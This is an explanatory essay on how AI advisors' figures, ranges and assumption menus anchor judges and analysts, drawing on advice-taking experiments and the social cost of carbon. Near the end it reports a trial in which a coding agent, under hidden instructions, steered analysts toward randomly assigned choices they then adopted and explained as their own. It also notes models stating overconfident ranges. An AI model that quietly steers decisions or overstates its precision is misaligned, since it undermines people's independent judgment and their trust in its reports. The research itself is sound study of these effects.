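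Rachlinski and colleagues report that warning people about anchors rarely prevents the effect, and that in one of their experiments judges who had to explain their awards were no less affected. An instruction may work better if it comes with a reason. American law triples damages in price-fixing cases, and Diamond and Casper found that jurors were more likely to follow an instruction to ignore the tripling if the judge explained its purpose. For an advisor, "This figure assumes retirement at 67, which the defendant disputes" may therefore work better than "this is only an estimate", because it gives the judge a reason to discount the figure.

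### When moving towards a number is reasonable

A judge who moves towards a die roll makes a mistake, but a careful estimate from someone with better data is evidence the judge should use. The experiments do not always distinguish between these cases. A plaintiff's demand may contain information about the injury, and Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that their students may have sensibly treated both lawyers' demands as expert opinions.

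One way to tell whether jurors treat a figure as evidence or are simply pulled towards it is to check whether it changes what they believe about the case. Bystranowski and colleagues describe a study in which larger demands led to larger awards without changing how severe jurors thought the harm was. If the jurors had treated the demand as evidence of a worse injury, their view of the injury should have changed too.

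Statistics also gives a rule for how far to move. Suppose two estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination starts at the judge's estimate and moves towards the advisor's by this share of the gap:

share = (judge's error)² / ((judge's error)² + (advisor's error)²)

Suppose a judge estimates that a cartel raised prices by 4%, and an AI advisor estimates 8%. If the judge's estimates are typically off by 2 percentage points and the advisor's by 4, the judge should move 2²/(2² + 4²), or 20%, of the way towards the advisor's figure, to 4.8%. A die roll carries no information about prices, so the judge should not move towards it at all.

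If the advisor says its typical error is 1 point when it is really 4, a judge who trusts that figure will move 80% of the way to the advisor's estimate, to 7.2%. Most tested models state ranges that are far too narrow, which can lead even a judge who follows the rule perfectly to make this mistake.

The rule treats the advisor's figure as a noisy measurement, but a disputed counterfactual figure also depends on the choice of assumptions. At a net discount rate of 1%, the 42-year-old worker's loss is $1.32 million with retirement at 67 and $1.08 million with retirement at 62. If an advisor reports only the first figure, a judge who has heard the evidence and settled on 62 has no reason to adjust their own estimate towards it, because the two figures differ only in the retirement age, which the judge has already decided.

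A judge who is unsure about retirement and moves halfway, to $1.20 million, in effect treats the two retirement ages as equally likely. That is sensible if the advisor chose 67 because of evidence about similar workers. If 67 was only the model's default, the figure is no evidence of when this worker would have retired, and moving towards it is closer to being swayed by a dice roll. The judge can't tell from the figure alone why the advisor used 67.

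### Withholding the figure

An advisor could avoid anchoring a judge by giving no figure, but the main objection is that the parties will still give theirs. In the truck case, the tribunal's 5% lay about halfway between the two sides' estimates. If courts respond to demands as the German law students did, a prosecutor who asks for an extra year adds about three and a half months to the sentence, and a neutral advisor who stays silent does nothing to offset this.

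People still find or guess a figure when an advisor withholds one. Diamond and Casper call hiding facts from jurors "blindfolding" and argue that it often fails because jurors guess what they aren't told. For example, courts usually don't tell jurors whether a driver had insurance, but most jurors assume the driver did. A judge who gets no figure from an official advisor may ask a chatbot, as Schopf did in the trust dispute.

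Awards are also inconsistent when nobody suggests a number. Among the Ohio judges who saw neither a television figure nor the three upheld awards, the middle half of awards for the lost arm ranged from $325,000 to $1.25 million.

The objection is a good reason to provide information, but a weaker reason to provide a single figure. The three upheld awards in Ohio are the nearest test of neutral numbers in these experiments, and seeing them changed the awards people gave even where there was nothing to correct. A neutral figure improves a decision only if it is closer to the truth than the figure the judge would otherwise have reached, and the advisor often can't know whether it is when it depends on a disputed assumption.

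The advisor can also choose when to show its figure. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that judges weigh the facts and settle on a tentative sentence before looking at the range recommended by sentencing guidelines. An AI advisor could likewise ask for the judge's provisional award before showing its estimate. The parties' demands may already have influenced that award, but recording it would show how far the judge moved after seeing the estimate.

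## What changes when an advisor gives a range

In experiments on advice, participants give a first estimate, see the advice and then give a final estimate. Researchers can test whether people follow a range more or less than a single figure by changing only the form of the advice.

### Weight of advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that a person covers:

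weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates a worker's lost earnings at $1.0 million, an AI advisor estimates $1.5 million, and the judge awards $1.3 million. The judge closed $0.3 million of the $0.5 million gap, so the weight on the advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. The weight is negative if the judge moves away from the advice, and undefined if the first estimate equals the advice.

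A weight of 0.5 gives the best results when the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. People usually give advice less weight than that. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found an average of about 0.3. In the paper's own experiment, 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's predictions on screen. The average weight was 0.51, with 0.48 when there was no time limit and 0.54 with a ten-second countdown.

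That 0.51 comes from a version of the measure that ignores whether a judge moves toward the advice or away from it. A judge who lowers an estimate from $1.0 million to $0.9 million after advice of $1.5 million has a weight of −0.2 under the usual formula but 0.14 under this one. The pathologists' estimates would also have varied a little over two weeks without any advice, and the measure counts such variation as reliance. A regression that kept the direction gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own estimate a weight of 0.55.

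The result also depends on how researchers combine different people's responses. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and presented it as coming from one of three sources.

| Source named | One weight fitted to all forecasts | Average of individual weights |
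|---|---|---|
| The city's own AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| A personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| A human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Forecasts far from the advice have more influence on the fitted weight. Suppose one forecaster starts 100 units from the advice and moves 60 units toward it, while another starts 10 units away and doesn't move. Their individual weights are 0.6 and 0, which average 0.3, but the single weight that best fits both forecasters is 0.59. In the table, the city's system has the highest weight by one method and the lowest by the other, so the experiment gives little reason to think that people trusted it more or less than the other sources.

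### Adding a range to a best guess

Developers of an AI advisor might worry that people will ignore advice that admits uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons tested this in 12 experiments with a total of 17,615 people (*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, 2023). In ten, participants predicted sports results, such as the total points in an American football game. In the other two, they predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by a date three weeks away, or how 100 other people had answered a survey.

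After making a prediction, participants saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human advisor. Some also saw a range around it, for example a best guess of 45 points with a 75% chance that the teams would score between 30 and 60. In most of the experiments, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's, and accurate predictions earned them money.

Adding the range made people more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small, typically about three percentage points. In the largest experiment, with 3,842 people, the share of choices that went to the model's guess rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. In the COVID-19 experiment, the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52. The width of the range made almost no difference in the survey experiment, where people chose the advisor's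 guess 34.8% of the time without a range, 40.6% with a 75% range and 40.8% with a 95% range.

These results suggest that giving a reasonable range doesn't reduce an advisor's influence, but more influence isn't always good. In one baseball experiment, the advisor's forecasts were random numbers, and participants' own forecasts were more accurate. Adding a range still raised the share of choices that went to the advisor from 31.1% to 35.4%. Participants who first saw how the advisor had done on 15 past games followed the advice about four percentage points less often, but the range's effect did not differ significantly between them and the other participants.

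A range also lets people check their own estimates. Gaertig and Simmons grouped all participants, including those who never saw the advisor's range, by whether their first estimate fell inside it.

| Experiment and measure | First estimate | Without a range | With a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, largest experiment: chose the model's guess | Inside | 23.6% | 26.5% |
| | Outside | 56.2% | 60.5% |
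| COVID-19 deaths: weight of advice | Inside | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| | Outside | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Survey answers, 95% range: chose the advisor's guess | Inside | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| | Outside | 36.3% | 46.3% |

In 11 experiments, the researchers could separate people whose first estimate fell outside the range from people whose estimate fell inside it. Seeing the range significantly increased advice-following among people outside it in eight experiments, and among people inside it in two. In the COVID-19 experiment, it significantly reduced the weight that people inside the range gave to the advice. The analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense, because people outside a 95% range learn that their estimate is probably wrong, while people inside it may see no need to change theirs.

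### Wider ranges and different kinds of uncertainty

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) varied the width of the range far more. In their first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a range from a simulated AI system, and could then revise their estimates. The narrowest range extended 3% on either side of its midpoint and the widest extended 90%. The system gave no best guess.

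People relied on the AI less as its range widened. In the group that learned about ordinary variation in prices, when a person's first estimate lay outside the range, the researchers' fitted equation gives the AI's advice a weight of about 0.84 for a range of ±10% and 0.57 for ±90%. When the first estimate lay inside the range, the weight was about 0.3 at any width. A wider range also contains more people's first estimates, which lowers average reliance further.

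This doesn't contradict the results of Gaertig and Simmons, who always gave a best guess and mostly compared a moderate range with no range at all. The measurement may also explain part of the fall in reliance, because Holstein and colleagues calculated the weight as movement towards the range's midpoint, which participants never saw. Suppose a buyer values a house at $100,000 and then moves just far enough to reach the AI's range. If the range is $180,000 to $220,000, the buyer moves to $180,000, which is 80% of the way to the midpoint, so the weight is 0.8. If the range is $120,000 to $280,000, the buyer moves to $120,000, and the weight is only 0.2. The measured weight falls even though the buyer accepted both ranges completely.

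The experiment also tested whether it helps to name the kind of uncertainty. Half of the participants learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty", which comes from price variation that the known facts about a house don't explain. The other half learned that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", which arises when the AI has seen too few similar houses. The label made no significant difference. Reliance seemed to fall faster as the range widened when the label was "knowledge uncertainty", but this could be due to chance.

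In a second experiment, another 80 people saw either the range alone or the range with separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from very low to very high. The average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, not a clear difference. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the ratings rejected the advice more often when uncertainty was high. When both ratings were very high, the median weight was zero. Holstein and colleagues didn't examine whether rejecting the advice made the final estimates more accurate.

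Neither label describes an identification problem, which more records of the same kind would not solve. These experiments therefore can't show how a judge would react to learning that a range is wide because experts dispute an assumption.

A range can also describe the advisor's reliability instead of the quantity being estimated. *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice* (Nguyen, 2026) is a planned trial, registered on 31 August 2026, in which 300 people will estimate the calories in photographed meals with help from an AI system. Some will read that the system was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, some will read that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, and some will read nothing about its accuracy. Nguyen predicts that the range will lead people who dislike unknown odds to rely less on the system and people who like them to rely on it more. The trial is due to run until the end of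 December 2026, and only its design is public so far.

### Whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of participants' decisions, because people can follow advice more closely without deciding any better. Participants read short descriptions of people and sorted each person into one of two categories, such as whether a student would pass or fail a course.

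In the first experiment, 445 participants received no AI help, the AI's prediction, or the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The prediction alone improved accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty improved it slightly more, although this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely.

The second experiment, with 600 participants, compared ways of showing uncertainty. Some displays gave a single probability and others a spread of probabilities, and the researchers drew each kind either with a needle or as a chart of dots. Neither choice made a clear difference to accuracy. For an advisor's developers, whether to show uncertainty may therefore matter more than how they draw it.

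The benefit may not carry over to damages, because a judge has to choose an amount rather than one of two categories. Marusich and colleagues also used the correct answers to check that the AI's uncertainty was informative before they showed it to anyone, and nobody can make that check for a but-for world. Even with good information about uncertainty, only 7 of 148 participants in the first experiment were more accurate than the AI's predictions, compared with 2 of 150 who saw the prediction alone.

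### The case for ranges

A single answer can make people forget that they don't know, which is one argument for giving a range. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was usually a mistake.

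In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, among participants with no money at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial stakes helped only a little. In another experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With these stakes, people without AI declined 41% of the time, while those with access to it declined 8% of the time. When the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, the figures were 39% and 7%.

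A court's equivalent of "I don't know" might be asking for more evidence about when warehouse workers retire before fixing an award. A range might make the need for that evidence clearer than a single figure, which could make it seem unnecessary. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare single answers with ranges, so this benefit is only a possibility. Their AI was also wrong by design, so the experiments don't show whether access to a more reliable AI would leave people better off overall.

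Another argument is that a range can sometimes be enough to make a decision. For the 42-year-old worker who can no longer work, the defensible choices of discount rate and retirement age gave losses from $0.89 million to $1.50 million. If the defendant offers $0.8 million to settle, the worker's lawyer can see that the offer is too low whichever expert is right, leaving aside the cost and risk of a trial. From a point estimate of $1.32 million alone, the lawyer couldn't tell whether different assumptions would bring the loss below the offer. If the defendant offers $1.2 million, which is within the range, the lawyer also needs to know which assumptions produce the higher and lower figures.

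### Being informative and being right

If an advisor said that the worker lost between nothing and $10 million, the range would almost certainly contain the true loss, but it would be no use to a court. In the 1990s, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They found that people often prefer a narrow range that just misses the true value to a much wider range that contains it.

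It can be sensible to prefer a narrow range that misses the true value to a wide one that contains it. If the true loss is $1.20 million, a range of $1.10 million to $1.19 million leads to a better award than a range of $0 to $10 million. The narrow range also has a better interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true value. In millions of dollars, the narrow range scores 0.09 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.29, and the wide one scores 10.

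The comparison is possible only because the example gives the true loss. A judge who sees a narrow range can't tell whether it is slightly off or completely wrong. Gaertig and Simmons cite earlier research in which people preferred overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones when they had no easy way to check accuracy. Nobody can check a counterfactual number, so experts who want more clients, or companies that want more users, may gain by narrowing their ranges.

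A useful range for a court is as narrow as the evidence allows, and the advisor should be able to say what would narrow it further. Better wage records might narrow the estimate of a worker's expected pay, but they would not help if the remaining width came from a dispute over whether to use past or current interest rates.

### When readers take the midpoint

A court has to name one sum, so a judge given a range may take the midpoint, which may not be the advisor's best guess. One model in the COVID-19 experiment gave a 95% range of 140,000 to 158,000 deaths and a best guess of 146,000. The midpoint is 149,000, so a reader who saw only the range and used the midpoint would have overstated the model's best guess by 3,000 deaths.

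For lost earnings, the midpoint of $0.89 million and $1.50 million is about $1.20 million. By coincidence, the claimant's 0% discount rate and the defendant's retirement age of 62 give the same figure. The opposite combination, a 3% rate with retirement at 67, gives $1.04 million. A judge who agreed with each side on one issue could reach either figure, but splitting the difference gives $1.20 million whichever side has the better argument on each issue.

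An advisor can discourage readers from taking the midpoint by stating its best guess along with the range. The best guess may act as an anchor, but the advisor will have chosen it for a reason. If the advisor has no best guess because the answer depends on a question the court must decide, it should say that the midpoint has no special status. None of these experiments measured how often readers take the midpoint when nobody gives them a best guess.

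### When the range is too narrow

Language models' stated ranges usually contain the true value much less often than they should, and a range that is too narrow can mislead a reader more than no range at all. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who saw the range gave the advice more weight if their first estimate lay outside it, and less if their estimate lay inside, than they did without the range. If judges react the same way, more of their first estimates will fall outside a range that is too narrow, and the advisor will gain influence because of its error.

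Suppose a judge's first estimate is $1.0 million and the advisor's best guess is $1.5 million. If the advisor reports the range the evidence justifies, $0.9 million to $2.1 million, the judge's estimate falls within that range, so the judge has little reason to change it. If the advisor instead reports $1.4 million to $1.6 million, with the same best guess and the same evidence, the judge's estimate looks like a mistake.

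Readers may not correct for this themselves. In the baseball experiment with random advice, seeing a record of the advisor's past forecasts made people more sceptical of it but did not clearly weaken the effect of its ranges. It is safer for developers to correct the ranges before anyone sees them, as far as conformal prediction allows.

### When the ends rest on different assumptions

Even a range of the right width can hide why its ends differ. The $0.89 million figure assumes a 3% net discount rate and retirement at 62, while the $1.50 million figure assumes a 0% rate and retirement at 67. If a judge settles either question, much of the range disappears:

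| What the judge has decided | Losses still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $0.89 million to $1.50 million |
| The worker would have retired at 62 | $0.89 million to $1.20 million |
| The worker would have retired at 67 | $1.04 million to $1.50 million |
| The net discount rate is 0% | $1.20 million to $1.50 million |
| The net discount rate is 1% | $1.08 million to $1.32 million |
| The net discount rate is 3% | $0.89 million to $1.04 million |

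The discount rate affects the loss more than the retirement age does in this example. Raising the rate from 0% to 3% reduces the loss by at least $0.31 million, while lowering the retirement age from 67 to 62 reduces it by at most $0.30 million. The range alone doesn't show this difference, and a judge who knew about it could spend more of the hearing on the discount rate.

The range also has no probability attached, though a reader used to statistical ranges may assume there is a 90% chance the true loss lies inside it. If the advisor adds a probability, it has to decide how likely the worker was to retire at 62, which may be the question the parties are asking the court to answer.

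Once the court decides when the worker would have retired, the range is out of date. A judge who finds that the worker would have retired at 62 should rule out every figure above $1.20 million, but can do so only if the advisor has shown which figures depend on retirement at 67.

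## Showing the assumptions and letting the decision maker choose

Putting a probability on a range may require an advisor to answer a question that the court should decide. An assumption menu leaves that question to the judge. How well this works depends on which assumptions the advisor lists and whether the judge actually chooses among them.

### Building a menu for the injured worker

The advisor first lists the forks. It can find them in the opposing experts' reports, in its own code and in the wording of the question. It then changes one choice at a time and records how far the figure moves. For the 42-year-old who can no longer earn $60,000 a year, a net discount rate of 1% and retirement at 67 give a loss of $1.32 million. Varying that calculation at four forks has these effects:

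| Fork | Options | Loss under each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net discount rate | 0% or 3% | $1.50 million or $1.04 million | $0.46 million |
| Retirement age | 67 or 62 | $1.32 million or $1.08 million | $0.24 million |
| Time out of work | None, or 4% of each year | $1.32 million or $1.27 million | $0.05 million |
| When the year's pay arrives | End or start of the year | $1.32 million or $1.33 million | $0.01 million |

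The discount rate and the retirement age belong in the menu. The other two assumptions can go in a note beneath it, since neither changes the loss by more than about 4%.

The ranking of the forks depends on which options the advisor tries at each one. The rates of 0% and 3% come from the two sides' experts. If the advisor instead uses the middle half of the rates in the 2017 survey of forensic economists, the loss varies by only $0.20 million, and the retirement age becomes the more important fork. An advisor that tries extreme options at one fork and moderate options at another can rank the forks wrongly even if its arithmetic is right.

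Changing one choice at a time also misses how forks interact. The retirement age, for example, matters less at a higher discount rate. Once the list is down to two or three forks, the advisor should calculate every combination. Here that gives six estimates. A third fork with two options would raise the number to 12, and a fourth would raise it to 24, which is more than most people will read.

Each option then needs the best reason for it, in words its supporters would accept:

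| Net discount rate | Best reason | Stops work at 62 | Stops work at 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Wages will grow as fast as safe investments | $1.20 million | $1.50 million |
| 1% | It was the median rate in the 2017 survey | $1.08 million | $1.32 million |
| 3% | The worker can put part of the award in shares and earn more | $0.89 million | $1.04 million |

The best reason to assume 67 is that Americans of the worker's age cannot draw a full Social Security pension before then. The best reason to assume 62 is that they can start drawing a reduced pension at 62, and somebody in a physically hard job may want to.

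The advisor should also mark which questions are matters of fact, law or value, because different people have the authority to answer them. When this worker would have retired is a question of fact, and records of when former colleagues stopped work would help answer it. The discount rate involves all three kinds of question. How fast wages will grow is a question of fact, and which rate a court may use is a question of law. In England and Wales a government minister sets the rate. In Pennsylvania the state supreme court ruled in 1980 that future interest and inflation cancel out, so a judge there would start from the 0% row. Whether an injured person should have to take stock market risks to replace lost wages is a question of value, unless the law has settled it. An economist who chooses 3% may not realize that the choice answers this question.

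A judge may prefer an option that is not on the menu. If the evidence supports retirement at 65, for example, the advisor should rerun the calculation with that age, which gives $1.23 million at a 1% rate. Where no fork dominates, as with some of Gao and Xiao's market measures, each cell should show a range. If every option depends on the same doubtful assumption, the advisor can add a row that drops it, as Manski's bounds do.

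### The social cost of carbon

The US government published a menu of this kind, with interruptions, from 2010 to 2025 for the social cost of carbon, which is an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody can observe this harm directly, because that would require comparing the world's future with and without that tonne. Officials used the estimates to judge whether rules that cut emissions were worth their cost.

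Much of the harm lies decades or centuries ahead, so the discount rate has a very large effect. In February 2021 a group of federal agencies, the Interagency Working Group, gave these figures for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars:

| Discount rate | Harm per tonne |
|---|---|
| 5% | $14 |
| 3% | $51 |
| 2.5% | $76 |
| 3%, in a case of unusually high harm | $152 |

The first three figures are averages over many runs of the models, and the fourth is the 95th percentile. A rule that cut emissions for $40 a tonne would be worth its cost at 3% but not at 5%.

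In its first table, in 2010, the group called the 3% average its central value but stressed the importance of using all four figures. Many users relied on the central one. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced limits on power stations' emissions in 2015, its summary gave only the 3% result, $20 billion in climate benefits in 2030, and left the other rates to the full analysis. By 2021, journalists and politicians commonly cited $51 as the social cost of carbon. Officials may have had good reasons to prefer 3%, so this history doesn't prove that the label "central" swayed them. But the label did make it easy to treat one of the four figures as the only estimate.

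The table also left out a choice that affected the estimate about as much as the one it showed. The group counted harm to the whole world and explained this choice in its text, but no column gave the alternative. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group, and the EPA began counting only harm within the United States. At a 3% rate, that reduced the figure to about $7 a tonne. Whether a country should count harm to foreigners is a question of value and perhaps of law, and the table didn't show how much the estimate depended on the answer.

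The Biden administration brought back the global figures in 2021. In 2023 the EPA issued its own, higher figures: $120 at a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. The earlier table had given $76 at 2.5%. The EPA's figure at that rate was higher because the agency had updated the climate and economic models. A menu therefore needs a date and a list of the assumptions that all its rows share.

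In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group again and withdrew its estimates. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to leave the dollar value of greenhouse gas emissions out of their analyses unless a statute required it. Leaving climate harm out of a rule's total costs and benefits has the same effect as valuing it at zero, an option the table did not include.

### Choosing from several forecasts

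Experiments with multiple forecasts come closer than the history of one table to showing how people use several figures at once. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) asked Americans to play a Red Cross manager who protects alpacas in Peru from cold nights. Sending blankets costs $1,000, while not sending them costs $5,000 if the temperature falls below freezing and nothing otherwise. With one forecast, sending blankets costs less on average if the chance of freezing is above 20%, since 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000.

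With several forecasts, that rule no longer determines the decision. Suppose seven reliable agencies put the chance of freezing at 3%, 6%, 7%, 10%, 17%, 24% and 30%. A manager who treats all seven as equally likely uses the average, about 14%, and keeps the money, while one who plans for the worst forecast sends blankets.

Sarma and colleagues modelled each person as acting on a weighted average of the highest and lowest forecasts, and worked out the weights from people's choices. In this example, a person who sends blankets must put at least 63% of the weight on the highest forecast, because 0.63 × 30 + 0.37 × 3 is about 20.

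In the first experiment, 156 people saw seven evenly spread forecasts, either as separate curves or as a band that showed only the outer limits. With both displays, people gave more weight to the worst case than to the best. In the second experiment, 142 people saw 20 forecasts, 19 bunched near one end and one far away. People relied mainly on the bunch and tended to discount the outlier, though on average they still leaned somewhat towards caution.

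The researchers didn't score the decisions that involved several forecasts, because that would have meant declaring one decision rule correct. The experiments therefore show how people decide but not whether they decide well. A damages award also has no obvious worst case to give extra weight to, since paying too much harms the defendant and paying too little harms the worker. An official deciding whether to fund a training course has a clearer worst case, and a menu of estimates might make that official more cautious than a single figure would.

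Because people tend to discount outliers, the way an advisor divides its estimates into rows can affect which ones they take seriously. Suppose a menu has five rows for retirement at 67, each with a slightly different wage forecast, and one row for retirement at 62. A decision maker might dismiss the last row as an outlier, even though retirement at 67 has more rows only because the advisor divided it more finely. The advisor can avoid this by giving each real alternative one row.

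### Changing the choices behind an answer

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built a system that presents one choice at a time, rather than every combination at once as a table does. It handles open-ended questions, such as whether we should fear death. AI agents identify the framings, assumptions and values on which defensible answers differ, and arrange them as a branching series of decisions. They then check each decision for flaws, such as a missing option or two options that amount to the same thing, and repair any that fail. An expert in each subject helped the researchers adjust the system.

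A user who asks about death might first choose whether to treat it as annihilation or as a transition to something else, then make further choices before getting an answer. The user can go back, change a choice and read the new answer, or trace two answers back to the choice where they split.

Fifteen people tried the system for philosophy, poetry, or writing rules on how an AI should respond to controversial or risky requests. They said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore the alternatives. Their accounts don't show that they made better decisions. Every participant used a more ordinary method first, such as ChatGPT, so they had already thought about the subject. The philosophy participants, for example, used the system to revise essays they had already written. The questions also had no agreed answers for scoring the results.

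One advantage of a damages menu over this system is that the loss can be calculated by arithmetic once a judge picks a discount rate and a retirement age. In the conceptual multiverse, a language model writes the answer at the end of each path, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that models can misrepresent a viewpoint they are asked to adopt. Their checks are meant to limit this problem.

### Experts who let the agent choose

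The main objection to menus is that people may leave the choice to the advisor. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent does the calculations and the experts still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption.

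Fifty professional analysts, all with experience of estimating causes and effects, spent about an hour working with Anthropic's Claude Code. They had data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They estimated how far the service had raised productivity, then recommended either extending it to all farms or ending it. Farms had joined by choice, so the analysts needed a counterfactual number, the productivity of those farms without the service. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced:

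| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per dollar of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only those that enrolled |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

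For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent's favoured option was random.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If about 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other, the gap is 72 percentage points, which is the effect Herdağdelen and colleagues report. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, analysts who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view switched 60% of the time when it disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

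The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. It shifted the share of analysts who chose an option by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). It may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that 23-point effect was even less certain (p = 0.110).

The recommendation also depended on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, how the agent leaned on four analytical choices was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore be able to influence a verdict through its analytical choices without arguing for that verdict.

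Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. If judges explained their decisions the same way, an appeal court could not tell from the written reasons how a judge had arrived at a view of the discount rate.

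The trial has several limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the analysts had started. They used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had no more than two years' professional experience in analysis, although IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Every agent had an assigned lean, so the trial can't show how often analysts would have agreed with an agent without one. Such an agent would not have been neutral, though, since it picked the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers ran it without an assigned lean.

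Going along with the agent also may not have been a mistake. Both options were defensible, and many analysts probably had no opinion until the agent offered one. A judge who has heard two days of evidence about retirement has probably already formed an opinion. Professionals don't always defer to AI, either. *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (DIW Berlin, 2026) describes an experiment with 372 Danish family doctors in which an AI diagnosis persuaded the doctors less than an equally informative quick test.

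Taking the agent away would probably make analyses slower and more prone to serious errors. IT之家 reports serious flaws in the method or code of 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The study randomized which way each agent leaned but not who had one, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

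Delegating more of the work to an AI may also introduce errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

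### Remedies for deference

The agent in the trial argued for one option instead of offering a menu, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The trial is therefore strong evidence against an advisor that argues for one option, but weaker evidence against a menu that gives reasons for every option. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or present the best argument for each option, but they tested neither.

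The case for asking first is that on 77% of the decisions, the agent had stated its preference before the analyst took a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game in which timing also seemed to matter, with people accepting 35% of early random suggestions and 25% of late ones.

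Asking first is only a partial remedy, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. A more certain benefit is that it leaves a record. If a judge writes down 62 and later awards the figure for 67, the parties can ask what changed. Asking first may also make the agent more consistent. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the framing of a request may influence an agent's analysis less when the user specifies the quantity to estimate.

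Giving the best argument for both sides addresses the agent's one-sidedness more directly, but equal arguments may not lead to consistent decisions. In the German sentencing experiment by Imhoff and Nickolaus, moving the two opposing demands further apart barely changed the average sentence but made individual sentences vary more. Strong arguments for both 62 and 67 could likewise make an award depend more on which judge hears the case.

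That may still be better than having one model push every judge the same way. A party can appeal against an unusual award, but nobody would notice a bias that all the awards shared. IT之家 reports that the researchers similarly warn that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus.

An advisor could also state no preference. Judging by the 91% figure, the preference would probably still exist, and it could affect how the advisor orders the rows or how carefully it makes each argument. An advisor that wants to stay neutral should at least avoid highlighting a row, since people in the game PsyPost describes accepted a default option about 88% of the time. Staying silent can also withhold useful knowledge. If the advisor has records showing that most of the worker's colleagues retired by 63, it should tell the judge.

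The opposite approach is to state the lean openly. In the trial, the analysts could already see which option their agent favoured, but not why, and most of them followed it. So telling the judge "I prefer 67" would probably change little. Saying "I used 67 because it is the full pension age, and I have no evidence about this worker" gives the judge a reason to discount the preference. The trial can't show whether the analysts would have resisted more if they had known about the coin flips.

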